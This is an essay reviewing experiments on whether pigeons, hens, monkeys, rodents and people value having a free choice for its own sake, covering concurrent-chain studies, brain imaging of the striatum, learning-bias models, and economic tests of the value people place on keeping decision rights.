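In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) tested pigeons with a two-stage procedure called a concurrent-chain schedule. In the first stage, two white keys light up. After an interval that averages 30 seconds, a peck on one of them turns both off and lights the coloured keys above the pecked key. In the second stage, the first peck after 20 seconds brings food, and then the white keys come back on. Either white key may be ready at any moment, so a pigeon does best to peck at both. The share of first-stage pecks on each key measures the pigeon's preference.

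The first stage is needed because how often a pigeon pecks for food is a poor measure of how much it likes a key. If one key gives food for slow pecking and another for fast pecking, a pigeon will peck the second more often even if it likes both equally.

Catania's experiment gave three pigeons a choice between a free side, where two keys lit up and either could bring food, and a forced side, where only one lit up. Catania swapped the sides repeatedly, and the pigeons' preferences moved towards the free side on 20 of 21 occasions. But the sides also differed in the number and variety of lit keys, which might have affected the preference. The pigeons also liked information. When only one of two keys brought food, they preferred the keys to have different colours that showed which one it was, rather than the same colour.

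That is why Catania and Sagvolden, in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, used the four-key displays described earlier. The free side had three green keys that produced food, and the forced side had only one. When the odd-coloured key could be in any of the four positions, seeing its position gave the pigeon log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information on either side. The pigeons still consistently preferred the free side.

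Free choice could still have had a small practical advantage, because a pigeon's favourite position was green three times in four on the free side but only one time in four on the forced side. Catania and Sagvolden therefore also fixed the odd key in positions where the pigeons had pecked quickly or slowly. The size of the preference did not vary systematically with pecking rate, so convenience is unlikely to explain all of it.

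Another possibility is that three green keys are more attractive than one because green has come to signal food. In *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, Catania, Ono and de Souza (2005) consider this implausible because adding more keys does not reliably strengthen the preference. Earlier experiments had also shown that the number of keys matters more than the area available for pecking.

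The preference is small, typically a shift of 0.1 or less in the share of first-stage pecks. Suppose a pigeon gives the left key 52.5% of its pecks when free choice is on the left and 47.5% when it is on the right. Catania, Ono and de Souza compare this with how a pigeon might divide its pecks between a key that delivers food 52.5 times an hour and one that delivers it 47.5 times. By that comparison, free choice is worth about as much to the pigeon as a tenth more food.

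### Hens with favourite keys

Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, repeated Catania's first experiment with six hens. Their preferences moved towards the free-choice side on 38 of 42 occasions. From one condition to the next, the share of pecks on the left changed by an average of 0.127 in the most responsive hen and 0.024 in the least responsive.

The hens seldom switched between the two keys once both were lit. Goldsmith concludes that they liked having an option they rarely used. But a hen that went straight to one key may have been using the choice to get her favourite key. Two of the hens favoured the right-hand key whatever its colour, and another favoured particular colours. The free-choice side always included the favourite, while the forced side often did not. The food was the same on both sides, so getting the favourite key would be a very small benefit, but the preference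 for free choice was also small.

The hens could also earn unequal amounts of food from the two sides, because the two white keys ran on separate timers. In a second experiment, Goldsmith linked the timers to even out the food, and the preference was weaker. Shortening the first stage in a third experiment did not restore it. Uneven food may have exaggerated the original result. The preference could also have weakened because the hens had learned before the study to associate choice with reward, and then lost some of that association during the first experiment's more than 80 daily sessions, in which choosing brought no extra food.

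### Options that pigeons never take

Catania, Ono and de Souza removed one possible advantage of free choice, getting a favourite key, by making one option clearly worse. Five pigeons learned that a green key gave food after 20 seconds, a yellow key after 40 seconds and a red key never. The free side then offered green and yellow, and the forced side green and red. The pigeons pecked almost only green on both sides and got all their food from it, but their preferences still moved in the direction expected from a preference for free choice at 10 of 12 changes of condition. The researchers compare the pigeons to a diner who always orders seafood but slightly prefers a restaurant that also serves meat.

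The result is fragile because the shifts were small in two pigeons and short-lived in a third, and the researchers left out two more birds whose tests had gone wrong. Yellow, unlike red, had also signaled food, so the pigeons may have liked the sight of yellow. They did not seem to be avoiding red. The researchers removed the yellow key so that the birds chose between green alone and green with red, and the three pigeons that still gave steady results showed no sign of disliking the side with red.

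Novelty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the preference for free choice. In *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, Koichi Ono found that pigeons quickly came to prefer whichever kind of second stage they had not experienced recently. Birds that had just had sessions with free choice on both sides shifted towards forced choice. This change took longer to appear when the second stage ended in food only half the time.

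In the experiment with the yellow key, the pigeons had just come from a period with only forced choice each time the free side appeared, so they could have preferred it because it was new. Catania's 1975 pigeons and the hens encountered both kinds of second stage in the same sessions, so novelty is less likely to explain their behaviour.

Pigeons can also avoid a choice because of an option they don't take. In *Escape from Freedom*, Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981) let pigeons choose between two sides of an experiment. One side offered a red key, which gave food immediately but briefly, and a green key, which gave four seconds of food after a delay. The other side offered only the green key. When red gave up to two seconds of food, the pigeons always took it and strongly preferred the side with both keys. When red gave only a quarter of a second, they began to take green when both keys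 were available, but strongly preferred the side with only the green key.

The difference in food between the two sides could not explain this preference. The pigeons also did not avoid the red key when it appeared alone, or avoid having several keys. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the appeal of choice depends on the options. The most natural explanation seems to be that immediate food is tempting and unpleasant to resist, while the slow yellow key offered no such temptation. The experiment did not test this directly.

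Pigeons could value choice for its own sake and still avoid this free choice if the discomfort outweighed a bonus worth only a tenth more food. But the result rules out a bonus that always makes the free side more attractive. In the equation for the two-stage experiment, either b would have to depend on the options, or a separate term would have to be subtracted for temptation.

### Monkeys that set their own task order

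In *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014) studied five rhesus monkeys and six capuchins that earned food pellets by doing four easy computer tasks, such as chasing a moving circle with a cursor or matching pictures. Each round began with a choice between two icons, one that let the monkey choose the order of the tasks and one that had the computer set it. Either way, the monkey had to finish all four tasks before the next round.

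In the first tests, the computer copied the order the monkey had last chosen, and no monkey reliably preferred to choose. Perdue and colleagues then switched to random orders, gave the monkeys about 500 rounds with each of three successive pairs of icons, and afterwards did the same with copied orders. The table shows the average share of trials on which the monkeys picked the icon for choosing.

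| Computer's order | Monkeys | First pair of icons | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Rhesus | 53% | 61% | 80% |
| Random | Capuchin | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| Copied | Rhesus | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| Copied | Capuchin | 45% | 53% | 48% |

By the third pair of icons, all 11 monkeys preferred choosing the order of their tasks to having a random order. This is a much stronger preference than the pigeons', but the monkeys had favourite orders, and if they put the quickest tasks first, choosing got them their pellets sooner in each round. Perdue and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the preference. They doubt it is the whole explanation, because the preference appeared within the first 40 rounds of the third pair, before the monkeys had much experience of how its two icons differed. But the monkeys may have learned from the first two pairs that one icon led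 to their favourite order, and so looked for that icon straight away in the third.

The copied order removes this advantage, and most of the preference disappears. With the third pair, four of the five rhesus monkeys still preferred to choose, on 55% to 64% of trials, while none of the capuchins did. The paper states that no monkey ever preferred the copied order, but its statistical test could detect only a preference for choosing. With the first pair, one capuchin picked the icon for choosing on 23% of trials and another on 37%, far too rarely to be explained by chance. Perhaps they liked the look of the other icon. If so, the look of the icons could also explain some of the preferences for choosing.

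Englund and Cronin cite this study as evidence that animals enjoy making choices for its own sake. The comparison with copied orders supports that weakly for rhesus monkeys and not at all for capuchins. Englund and Cronin also describe an experiment in which an icon shrank each time a capuchin passed it over, until it vanished. The capuchins occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which kept it available. They may have valued having the option for its own sake, but they would have done the same if they expected their tastes to change or disliked seeing things disappear.

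### Learned or inherited?

Catania and Sagvolden suggested two possible origins for the pigeons' preference. Individual animals may learn that what they want at a given moment is more often available when they have a choice, or natural selection may have favoured animals that preferred having a choice.

If pigeons learn to prefer free choice, the preference should be stronger when more keys are available. For a pigeon equally likely to want any of four keys, the one it wants would be available a quarter of the time with one working key, half the time with two and three-quarters of the time with three. Extra keys do not reliably strengthen the preference, which Catania, Ono and de Souza see as a difficulty for the learning account. But the same arithmetic would have applied to the pigeon's ancestors, so natural selection should also have favoured a stronger preference for more options. The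 finding therefore does not favour either account.

Ono's results also leave open whether the preference is inherited. They show that a few weeks of experience can change which side a pigeon prefers, but experience could also change an inherited preference.

A better test would control what animals learn from the start. Chicks can feed themselves soon after hatching, so an experimenter could raise some with a single source of food and others with several sources that were always equally good. A third group would always get worse food by choosing a source than by eating what they were given. If even the chicks that had never gained from choosing later preferred a free choice, that would be good evidence for an inherited preference. If only chicks that had gained from choosing preferred it, learning would be the better explanation. The test could not remove all experience of choice, since every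 chick chooses where to stand and when to peck.

An inherited preference for choice would be stronger evidence that animals value choice for its own sake than a learned preference would, because a learned preference might last only as long as the animal expected choice to bring something better.

### Working for food that is free

Animals sometimes work for food even when identical food is available free, a behavior psychologists call contrafreeloading. In 1963, Glen Jensen trained rats to press a bar for food and then gave them free food as well. Many kept pressing, and rats that had made more rewarded presses in training tended to prefer the bar more strongly.

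This suggests that training was partly responsible. After hundreds of rewarded presses, a rat has a strong habit of getting food that way, while the free dish is new. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, agree that such effects may explain contrafreeloading after intensive training, but report that it also occurs in animals without any training.

The preference for earned food has limits. Carder and Berkowitz (1970), in *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food*, found that rats preferred earned food as long as the work was not too demanding. Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, found that most of their rats preferred free food. Domestic cats also generally take free food, and are a well-known exception among the species psychologists have tested.

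Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus argue that animals contrafreeload, or work for food when free food is available, to keep their information about food sources up to date. In the wild, a poor feeding place can become the best one without warning. A rat that occasionally presses a bar for food will know whether the bar still works if the free food runs out. This would explain why animals contrafreeload less when they are hungrier or the work is harder, since checking another source is then a greater burden. The researchers also report that contrafreeloading is most common when earning the food produces a moderate change in sights or sounds, and less common when the change is very small or very large. They argue that these sights and sounds are rewarding because they carry information.

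On this account, earning food is useful in the long run, but the animal need not know that and may just enjoy the click of the feeder. A desire for control could also weaken when an animal is hungry or tired, so those two findings are compatible with both explanations. The effect of sights and sounds is harder to explain by a desire for control, because a silent bar gives a rat as much control over its food as one that clicks and flashes.

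A fairer test would compare the bar with a feeder that made the same click and flash and delivered the same food at the same times, without the rat having to press anything. Both would then provide the same sensations, but the feeder would take less effort. If rats still preferred the bar after months in which neither source changed, control would explain the preference better than information would.

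### Kavanau's mice

In the 1960s, the biologist J. Lee Kavanau let captive mice press levers to switch lights and to start or stop a motor-driven running wheel. Kavanau and Brant (1965), in *Wheel-running Preferences of Peromyscus*, suggest that rodents may find controlling a wheel rewarding apart from the exercise.

The mice also tended to undo changes that someone else made. For example, they switched off a wheel that the experimenter had started, although at other times they started it themselves and ran in it. The mice seem to have objected to losing control, since simply liking or disliking a moving wheel cannot explain both behaviors.

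Timing could explain just as well why a mouse switches off a wheel that the experimenter started. A mouse that starts the wheel itself is ready to run, but one whose wheel starts unexpectedly may be frightened or busy with something else. To test this, the experimenter could start the wheel just as the mouse reached for the lever. If the mouse still switched it off, bad timing would not be the reason, though surprise might be.

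Evidence from rodents is still limited. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated Voss and Homzie's comparison using the controls from Catania and Sagvolden's work with pigeons. Recent research on effort in mice mostly addresses a different question. In *Willingness to work for sucrose*, mice could press a lever for a strong sugar solution or drink a weaker one for free. The mice preferred the strong solution, so their pressing does not show whether they would work for a drink when the same drink was available for free.

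## Human preference for choice and the brain's response to it

People can follow instructions, complete hundreds of trials and report afterwards what they believed, so experimenters can rule out more explanations for a preference in people than in pigeons or mice. Munuera and colleagues took advantage of this in three experiments with the two-stage design described earlier, in which one symbol led to a free choice between two pictures and the other led to a forced choice.

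A rewarded trial ended with a large green euro sign. The experimenters asked people to collect as many signs as they could, but the signs did not convert into cash. They promised people 30 euros for taking part and 10 more if they performed every trial correctly.

### Choosing when it cannot pay

In the first experiment, with 58 people, the forced picture paid as often as the better of the two free ones. In the blocks described earlier, these two pictures paid half the time or always. Most people also had a third block, in which both paid with probability 0.75 and the other free picture paid with probability 0.25. People picked the free symbol on 64% of trials overall, and at similar rates whether the better picture paid with probability 0.5 (65%), 0.75 (62%) or 1 (66%). Of the 58 people, 41 picked the free symbol more than half the time.

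The block with certain rewards is the most informative. Choosing there can only lose people rewards, and, for the reasons given earlier, noisy payoff estimates and revaluation of the chosen picture are unlikely to explain a preference for choice. But people were rewarded on 98.9% of free trials and on every forced trial, so they lost only about one reward in ninety by choosing.

People's preference for choice didn't fade as they got to know the pictures, as it should have if they were merely curious about them. It stayed level throughout the test when the better picture was rewarded with probability 0.75 or 1. When every picture was rewarded half the time, the preference started lower and rose. People also didn't seem to be seeking variety, since they kept picking the better free picture once they had found it. They may still have liked having a second picture available, as the pigeons with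 the yellow key perhaps did.

### What people give up for a choice

In the second experiment, with 36 new people, the better free picture always had a 0.75 probability of reward and the worse one 0.25. Munuera and colleagues set the forced picture's probability at 0.75 in the first block, then at 0.85 and 0.95 in random order. People chose the free side 68% of the time when the forced probability was 0.75, 49% when it was 0.85 and 39% when it was 0.95. A curve fitted to these results put the point of indifference at 0.88, so on average people would give up a 0.13 chance of reward to choose for themselves. At that point, the forced picture's chance of reward is 17% higher than the better free picture's.

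An average near 50% may not describe any individual, since it would also result if half the people always chose freely and the other half never did. A single pick of the free symbol could be a slip, so it means little that 32 of the 36 people picked it at least once in the block where the forced picture paid 0.95. The 39% average is harder to dismiss, because someone who picks the free symbol that often over 40 trials gives up about three of the 38 rewards that the forced picture would bring.

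People might have accepted this loss because they misjudged the odds, so the experimenters asked them after each block how often each picture paid. The estimates were fairly accurate, but they rose only about three-quarters as much as the true probabilities, so a true gap of 0.13 would have seemed more like 0.10. People did not overrate the free pictures compared with the forced ones.

The larger doubt is that the euro signs people gave up were points in a game, not money. Munuera and colleagues expect that paying real money for every success could eventually abolish the preference for choice in most people. Their figure is therefore not a cash price, unlike the payments people make to keep decision rights, which the next section covers.

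### Choices that go astray

The same 36 people had already done the third experiment. It was run first so that a badly paid free side would not discourage them from choosing. Every picture paid with probability 0.75. On the forced side, the computer now selected one of two pictures at random, so that side offered at least as much variety as the free side. People still picked the free symbol on 69% of trials, almost exactly as often as in the comparable block of the second experiment.

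The computer then swapped the picture a person had selected for the other one on 15% of trials in one block and 30% in another, on both the free and the forced side. With 30% swaps, the left picture appears with probability 0.7 after a left key press and 0.3 after a right key press. The contingency between key and picture therefore falls from 1 to 0.4, and empowerment over the picture falls with it. Yet the share of free picks fell by only 2.4 points with 15% swaps and 5.4 points with 30%, and these drops could be due to chance.

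If people had wanted control over which picture appeared, cutting that control by more than half should have made the free side noticeably less attractive. Perhaps they never cared which picture appeared, since all the pictures paid equally often. People here seem to be attracted to making the selection, regardless of what happens to it afterwards.

Munuera and colleagues give control a larger role. They found that as swaps became more common, people were less likely to switch to the free side after a forced trial, but just as likely as before to choose it again after a free one. After a trial without a swap, people tended to pick the same picture again if it had been rewarded and were more likely to change if it had not. After a swap, they mostly repeated their pick whether or not it had been rewarded. The researchers interpret this repetition as an attempt to keep control at the expense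 of reward.

But repeating a pick did not reduce the expected reward, since every picture paid equally often. There is also a simpler explanation. Someone who learns only from the results of their own picks will ignore the outcome after a swap, because it belongs to a picture they did not pick.

### A bonus and a fear of the worst

To explain why people differed, Munuera and colleagues fitted 48 versions of a reinforcement-learning model to each person's behaviour. Some versions added a fixed bonus to whatever reward followed a free choice. Some also let people give weight to the worse picture, even if they did not intend to pick it. Once a person has learned the payoffs, a model with both features gives

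value of the free side = β × (better picture) + (1 − β) × (worse picture) + b

where b is the bonus and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 1, the person looks only at the better picture, as in the equation given earlier. With a lower β, the person is what the researchers call pessimistic.

Someone with β = 0.8 and b = 0.1 prefers to choose when every picture pays half the time, because the free side is worth 0.6 and the forced side 0.5. When the two free pictures pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, both sides are worth 0.75. When one free picture always pays and the other never does, the free side is worth 0.9 and the forced side 1, so the same person would rather let the computer select. A person's preference for choice can therefore reverse between blocks even though the bonus stays the same.

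For 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free side in the first experiment, the best model included a bonus. The pessimistic version fitted 16 of the 58 people best (28%), and for 14 of those 16 it also included a bonus. Most pessimists liked choosing when rewards were uncertain on both sides, but liked it less as the gap between the two free pictures widened. The most pessimistic avoided choosing even though they rarely or never picked the worse picture. Similarly, the pigeons that avoided a side with a tempting red key were put off by an option they did not take.

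The researchers identified the pessimists from the same choices that pessimism is supposed to explain, so the decline in the pessimists' preference largely reflects how the model sorted them. The name "pessimist" may also be misleading, because a person who finds it tiresome to watch for the right key, or who worries about hitting the wrong one, would behave the same way.

A positive bonus may also reflect a dislike of being told which key to press rather than enjoyment of choosing, because the measure compares a free side with a forced side where only the marked key works. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a third symbol that leads straight to the reward, with no key to press. People who only dislike instructions should be content with that symbol.

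### Liking the promise of a choice

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) used brain imaging to study how people feel before they choose. A cue showed participants whether they would select one of two coloured options themselves or have to take the one the computer had selected. Both colours had the same chances of reward, so choosing brought no advantage. Participants reported liking the cue for choice trials more than the cue for no-choice trials.

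The cue that signaled a choice also produced more activity in several regions, particularly the ventral striatum. This lower part of the striatum, a region that also featured in the shock experiments, typically responds when people expect money or food. The scanner measures neural activity indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen that follow it by several seconds.

In a second study, *The value of exercising control over monetary gains and losses*, Leotti and Delgado (2014) tested whether people also like choosing when they can only lose. When one session mixed gain and loss trials, participants liked the choice cue more than the no-choice cue only if they could gain. For losses, neither liking nor the ventral striatum's response differed overall between the two cues, although people who liked choosing more also had a stronger response there. In a further experiment without gains,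 participants again preferred the choice cue, and the ventral striatum again responded more strongly to it.

The results make more sense if the appeal of choosing depends on how good the best outcome seems than if choosing adds a fixed bonus, which would not disappear when gains are also available. Escaping a loss is a mediocre result when gains are possible, but it is the best result one can get in a session with only losses. People would then find choosing attractive when they associate it with success, by whatever standard they are using at the time.

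### More options and better items

People value having several options partly because they are more likely to find something they like. Suppose items are worth anything from $0 to $10 to you, with every value equally likely. A single random item is worth $5 on average, the best of two $6.67 and the best of four $8. Someone who takes no pleasure in choosing would therefore pay up to $1.33 to have four items to choose from instead of two, and only paying more than that would suggest a free-choice premium.

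Fujiwara, Usui and colleagues (2013), in *Value of freedom to choose encoded by the human brain*, tried to separate the two kinds of value. Participants in a scanner repeatedly chose between a sum of money and the right to choose later from a given number of everyday items. This right was worth more money to them when there were more items. For some participants, the increase was larger than the better chance of getting an item they preferred could explain. For others, it was not.

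Activity in the middle part of the striatum increased with both the value of having more options and the value of the items themselves. Activity in the dorsolateral striatum, further up and to the side, was higher when people were offered more options, especially in those who overvalued having a choice. It was unrelated to the items' value. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that the dorsolateral region represents the value of the freedom that options provide.

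The difference between the regions suggests that the response was not just an expectation of better items, which should also have appeared in activity related to the items' value. But a larger number of items means more to inspect and a longer decision as well as more freedom, and people who are keen to choose may prepare for that more actively. The shock experiments showed that the dorsolateral striatum supports habits in rats, which gives no particular reason to expect a signal of freedom there.

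### From striatal activity to intrinsic value

Ly and colleagues cite these imaging studies in support of the view that an opportunity to choose is valuable in and of itself. To get from the scans to that conclusion, one has to accept four premises:

- Cues that promise a choice produce more activity in the striatum than cues that do not.
- This activity means that the person expects something rewarding.
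- What the person expects to be rewarding is the choice, not a better outcome.
- The choice is rewarding for its own sake, not because the person has learned to associate choosing with success.

The extra activity seems to be real. Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, found it in 122 people with a modified version of the task. They argued that the original did not clearly separate the anticipation of a choice from the arrival of the reward, so they varied the delay between selection and outcome, and the response to the choice cue remained. Within the striatum, they found this response in the putamen, which is more often associated with movement than is the nucleus accumbens, the best-known reward region of the ventral striatum.

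Whether this striatal activity means that people expect a reward depends partly on where in the striatum it occurs. *Dissociating motivation from reward in human striatal activity* describes a task in which people became more motivated as their expected reward got smaller. Activity in the caudate and putamen, the two largest parts of the striatum, rose with motivation, while activity in the nucleus accumbens rose with expected reward. Caudate and putamen activity was also more closely related to how aroused people said they felt, and nucleus accumbens activity to how much they said they liked what was coming.

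A cue that signals an upcoming choice also prompts people to prepare for it. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026) reports that several regions become active before people make a movement that can win money or prevent a loss, including the caudate, the cerebellum, the insula and the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. Romaniuk and colleagues found that choice cues also activated the cerebellum, insula and supplementary motor area, along with the putamen. Much of the response to a choice cue could therefore be preparation.

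Activity in the ventral striatum can reflect a decision as well as the value of a reward. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) reports recordings from 125 neurons in this region in two monkeys. The monkeys saw an object and decided whether to take the reward associated with it. One typical neuron fired more for more valuable objects, but only when the monkey was about to choose the object.

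As an invented example, suppose a brain region becomes active in 80% of situations where people expect a reward, and in 50% of situations where they are only getting ready to act. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, seeing the activity would raise the probability of an expected reward from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. That leaves a probability of about 38% that the person was only getting ready to act.

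The ratings suggest that the response in the ventral striatum does not reflect preparation alone. Participants said they liked the choice cue more, and in the 2014 study those who liked it more had a stronger response in this region. *Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice* likewise reports that activity in a network including the ventral striatum rose with how much people liked a set of options, whether they had to choose one or only rate the set.

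The expectation of a better outcome is harder to rule out as the reason people prefer to choose. Even when both colours have equal odds, people may not believe it, and someone who thinks they are good at picking the right colour will expect to win more by choosing. In the experiment by Romaniuk and colleagues, choosing did help, because one colour won points 80% of the time and the other 20%. The computer copied each person's earlier picks to even out the rewards, but the typical person still earned only about 62% as many points on forced trials as on free ones. The analysis of the scans corrected for this difference, but the finding that 93% of participants preferred to choose is uncorrected. Many of them may have preferred it simply because they noticed that choosing earned them more points.

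That leaves the possibility that people have learned to associate choosing with success. Brain activity cannot show whether they have, because the striatum also responds to cues whose value was learned, such as a shape that signals money. A scan would look much the same whether the value of choice was inborn, learned in childhood or learned in the previous ten minutes.

Null results add a little to these doubts. Romaniuk and colleagues used a learning model to look for a signal of each cue's learned value and found no overall difference between the choice cue and the other cue, though they suspect that the task was too easy for the model to work well. Cho, Smith and Delgado (2016), in *Reward Sensitivity Enhances Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Activation during Free Choice*, expected the striatum to respond more to free choice in people who are more sensitive to rewards, but did not find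 this in 33 people. Their test was weak because they scanned people while they were choosing, not while they were anticipating a choice, and because even on forced trials people could select one of two colours, provided that both led to the same kind of reward.

The ratings and behaviour are therefore the main evidence that people prefer having a choice. The scans make it more plausible that people who say they like a choice cue are reporting a real response, but they do little to explain why people like it.

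### Learning more from one's own successes

Cockburn, Collins and Frank proposed in 2014 that choice gains its appeal from a bias in learning. Their account starts from the way a simple learner updates its estimate of what an option is worth:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the result is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Bursts of dopamine in the striatum are thought to convey the positive errors. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that these errors have a larger effect after a free choice than after a forced one. This bias could be a by-product of how the brain assigns credit for a reward to recent actions.

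Suppose a picture gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. After forced choices, the learning rate is 0.1 for both good and bad surprises, and the estimated value settles around 0.5, which is correct. After free choices, the rate is 0.2 for good surprises but still 0.1 for bad ones, so the estimate settles at about 0.67, where the two kinds of surprise balance. A symbol takes on the estimated value of the pictures it leads to, so a learner that started with no preference for choice comes to prefer a symbol that leads to a free choice over one that leads to an identical forced picture.

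Experience does not correct this error, because the bias is in the learning rule. A preference learned this way could last indefinitely, even if choosing never brought any extra benefit. This weakens a test suggested at the beginning, which assumes that a learned value ought to fade over enough trials.

The evidence came from an experiment in which people learned about some items by choosing them and about others by being given them. People later preferred the items they had chosen to equally good items they had been given, but mainly when the items usually gave a reward. This pattern depended on a gene that affects learning in the striatum. In one genetic group, the preference was strongest for items that gave a reward 60% of the time and shrank as the chance of reward rose. Simulations suggested that the groups differ in the balance between two learning pathways, one that promotes actions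 and one that holds them back. The gene probably does not alter the extra learning from free choices, so this finding links the preference to the striatum but does not directly test the central idea.

Guaranteed rewards are a problem for the simple version of the account. If a free picture and a forced picture are both always rewarded, both estimates approach 1, and the larger learning rate only makes the free picture's estimate rise faster. With the rates above, the gap is about 0.08 after 24 rewards from each picture and 0.015 after 40, so the preference should fade. But in the first experiment by Munuera and colleagues, the preference was as strong with guaranteed rewards as with uncertain ones, and it stayed level during the test. A version with two pathways might explain this better, since the strength of an action in such a model need not settle at its chance of reward.

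People's own estimates also fit the account poorly. In the second experiment, people did not overrate the free pictures, although they might be expected to if free choice had inflated what they learned about them. However, the values that guide a quick choice may differ from the beliefs people report on a scale.

The fitted bonus does not show which of the two explanations is right. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that adding a bonus to freely chosen rewards can have similar effects to a larger learning rate for good surprises, and that it would probably take an experiment designed for the purpose to tell them apart. For a picture that is rewarded half the time, for example, a bonus of 0.17 would produce the same value of 0.67 as the larger learning rate can.

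### A preference from the first trial

People in the first experiment favoured the free symbol from the start of the test, although they had never before chosen between the two symbols. They could still have learned this preference during training, when they made dozens of free and forced selections, saw the symbol that preceded each kind, and received the rewards. Any extra learning from free choices would have had time to raise the value of the free symbol. In the researchers' models, people learn the values of the symbols in training and carry them into the test.

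When every picture gave a reward half the time, the preference did grow during the test. The learning account predicts a similar increase, because prediction errors are largest when rewards are least certain. The researchers' explanation, that people had not yet formed accurate estimates and were still sampling the pictures, would also fit the data.

Better evidence comes from questionnaires in which people prefer to have a choice among imaginary options. They never receive any of the options, so learning from rewards during the study can't explain their answers. But adults have had decades to learn to like choosing, especially if they learn more from good results when they have chosen freely.

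An experimenter could at least test whether learning within the session is necessary. One group would see the result of every trial, and another would receive all their rewards in a single sum at the end. Both groups would be told the exact odds, so that neither needed the results to learn them. If both groups preferred the free side equally, and paid as much for it, then amplified learning during the task would not be the cause. If only the group that saw its results came to prefer choosing, that would support the account proposed by Cockburn and colleagues over a fixed bonus for choosing.

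## Keeping and giving up decisions

In the experiments by Munuera and colleagues, the rewards people gave up to pick their own picture were points in a game. Economists have run similar tests with real money, mostly by offering people the chance to let someone else decide.

A decision right is the power to settle which of several options goes ahead. Delegation means letting another person, or a machine, do the selecting. A diner who asks a friend to order for her has delegated, but she can still call the waiter back, so what she eats continues to depend on what she does. A patient who tells a surgeon to decide during an operation can't intervene under anaesthetic. Both have given up the act of choosing, but only the patient has given up the power to take it back. (The diner's power is worth little if she hears the order too late, or can't tell a good dish from a bad one.)

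In most experiments on delegation, people are in the patient's position. Once they hand over a decision, they cannot reverse it.

### Paying to decide

People may keep a decision simply because they expect to decide better than anyone else, and they often overestimate their own ability. An experimenter has to separate this confidence from any preference for making decisions.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, made the odds explicit. One player, the principal, either kept a decision right or passed it to a second player, the agent. Whoever held the right picked one of two projects and chose how much effort to put into it. Effort cost that player money and determined the project's chance of success. The principal named the least effort they would accept from the agent, and the right passed to the agent only if the agent had chosen at least that much.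 The sensible minimum is the effort level at which keeping the right and giving it up are equally attractive to the principal.

Each principal's answers define two gambles, one from keeping the decision right and one from delegating it at the minimum they had set. The principals later priced both gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about the payoffs would price them equally. On average, principals priced the delegation gamble about 17% higher, so they had required a better gamble to give up the decision. Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the players knew the rule linking effort to the chance of success. Nor can risk aversion, which should already be reflected in both prices.

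*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured people's confidence before they took a quiz. They briefly saw each question and estimated their own chance of answering their questions correctly, and a partner's chance on a different quiz. They then repeatedly chose whether to bet on one of their own answers or one of their partner's, with a correct answer paying $20 either way. By their own estimates, they would have earned most by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average person gave up 8% to 15% of their expected winnings. Everyone took the quiz whichever bets they chose, so a love of puzzles can't explain the extra bets on themselves.

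The 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues suggests a weaker and less uniform preference. In that paper, the 64.9% figure comes from a separate group who never estimated any chances. People who could see their own estimates of the two chances bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, only about 3.6 points more than if they had followed those estimates. The gap was widest when the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, where betting on themselves cost people the least in expected winnings. In those cases they did so 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% if they had followed their estimates.

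The working paper also analyzes individual choices. By the more cautious of its two methods, 18 of 69 people paid to bet on themselves, 6 paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither. But 26 of those 45 faced at least one exact tie, and 19 of the 26 bet on themselves every time they faced one. Control may matter to many people mainly when the options are otherwise equal.

People also know more about themselves than about a partner, and may avoid bets whose odds they can't judge well. The evidence for this is mixed. When people received the most information about their partners, the overall gap shrank to 0.4 points, but the average of individual premiums was higher than in the other groups.

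### An adviser that is not a person

People might dislike depending on another person, regardless of how they feel about making decisions. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used computer algorithms as advisers instead of people. Fifty people repeatedly picked one of two shapes, in one block to win £10 and in another to avoid losing £10. People tried to find a rule, but the outcomes were random, so each person was right half the time and could expect £5 from a trial in the block where they could win money.

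On later trials, people could let an algorithm pick after seeing its success rate and fee. An algorithm that was always right and charged £2 would be worth £8, well above £5. But on average, people were equally likely to delegate or decide for themselves when the algorithm was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15. A person at that average would therefore turn down the £8 algorithm slightly more often than not. For losses, the premium was £4.18.

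Participants estimated their own accuracy at 57% on average, and adjusting for each person's estimate reduces the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. Participants saw no results during this part of the experiment, so they weren't choosing in order to learn.

The sums sound larger than they were. The experimenters paid people the average of ten trials drawn from 120, so giving up £3.15 on one trial cost about 2.6p in expected pay. Keeping control when they should have delegated, along with a few mistakes in the other direction, cost people only about 70p over the whole session. I̶n̶ ̶a̶d̶d̶i̶t̶i̶o̶n̶,̶

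The figure for losses is even less reliable. Offers in that block ranged from −£10 to £0, and the average point of indifference was −£0.82. If everyone's point had been within that range, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, could not have been much above £2.70, but the paper reports £7.23. Some of the estimates must therefore lie outside the range of offers, and a few extreme ones may have raised the average.

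Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues believe that participants knew they were losing money by keeping control, because the participants estimated fairly accurately how often they had decided correctly whether to delegate. But a person can know that about a quarter of these decisions were wrong without knowing which ones. Someone who thought they had delegated too often could give the same estimate.

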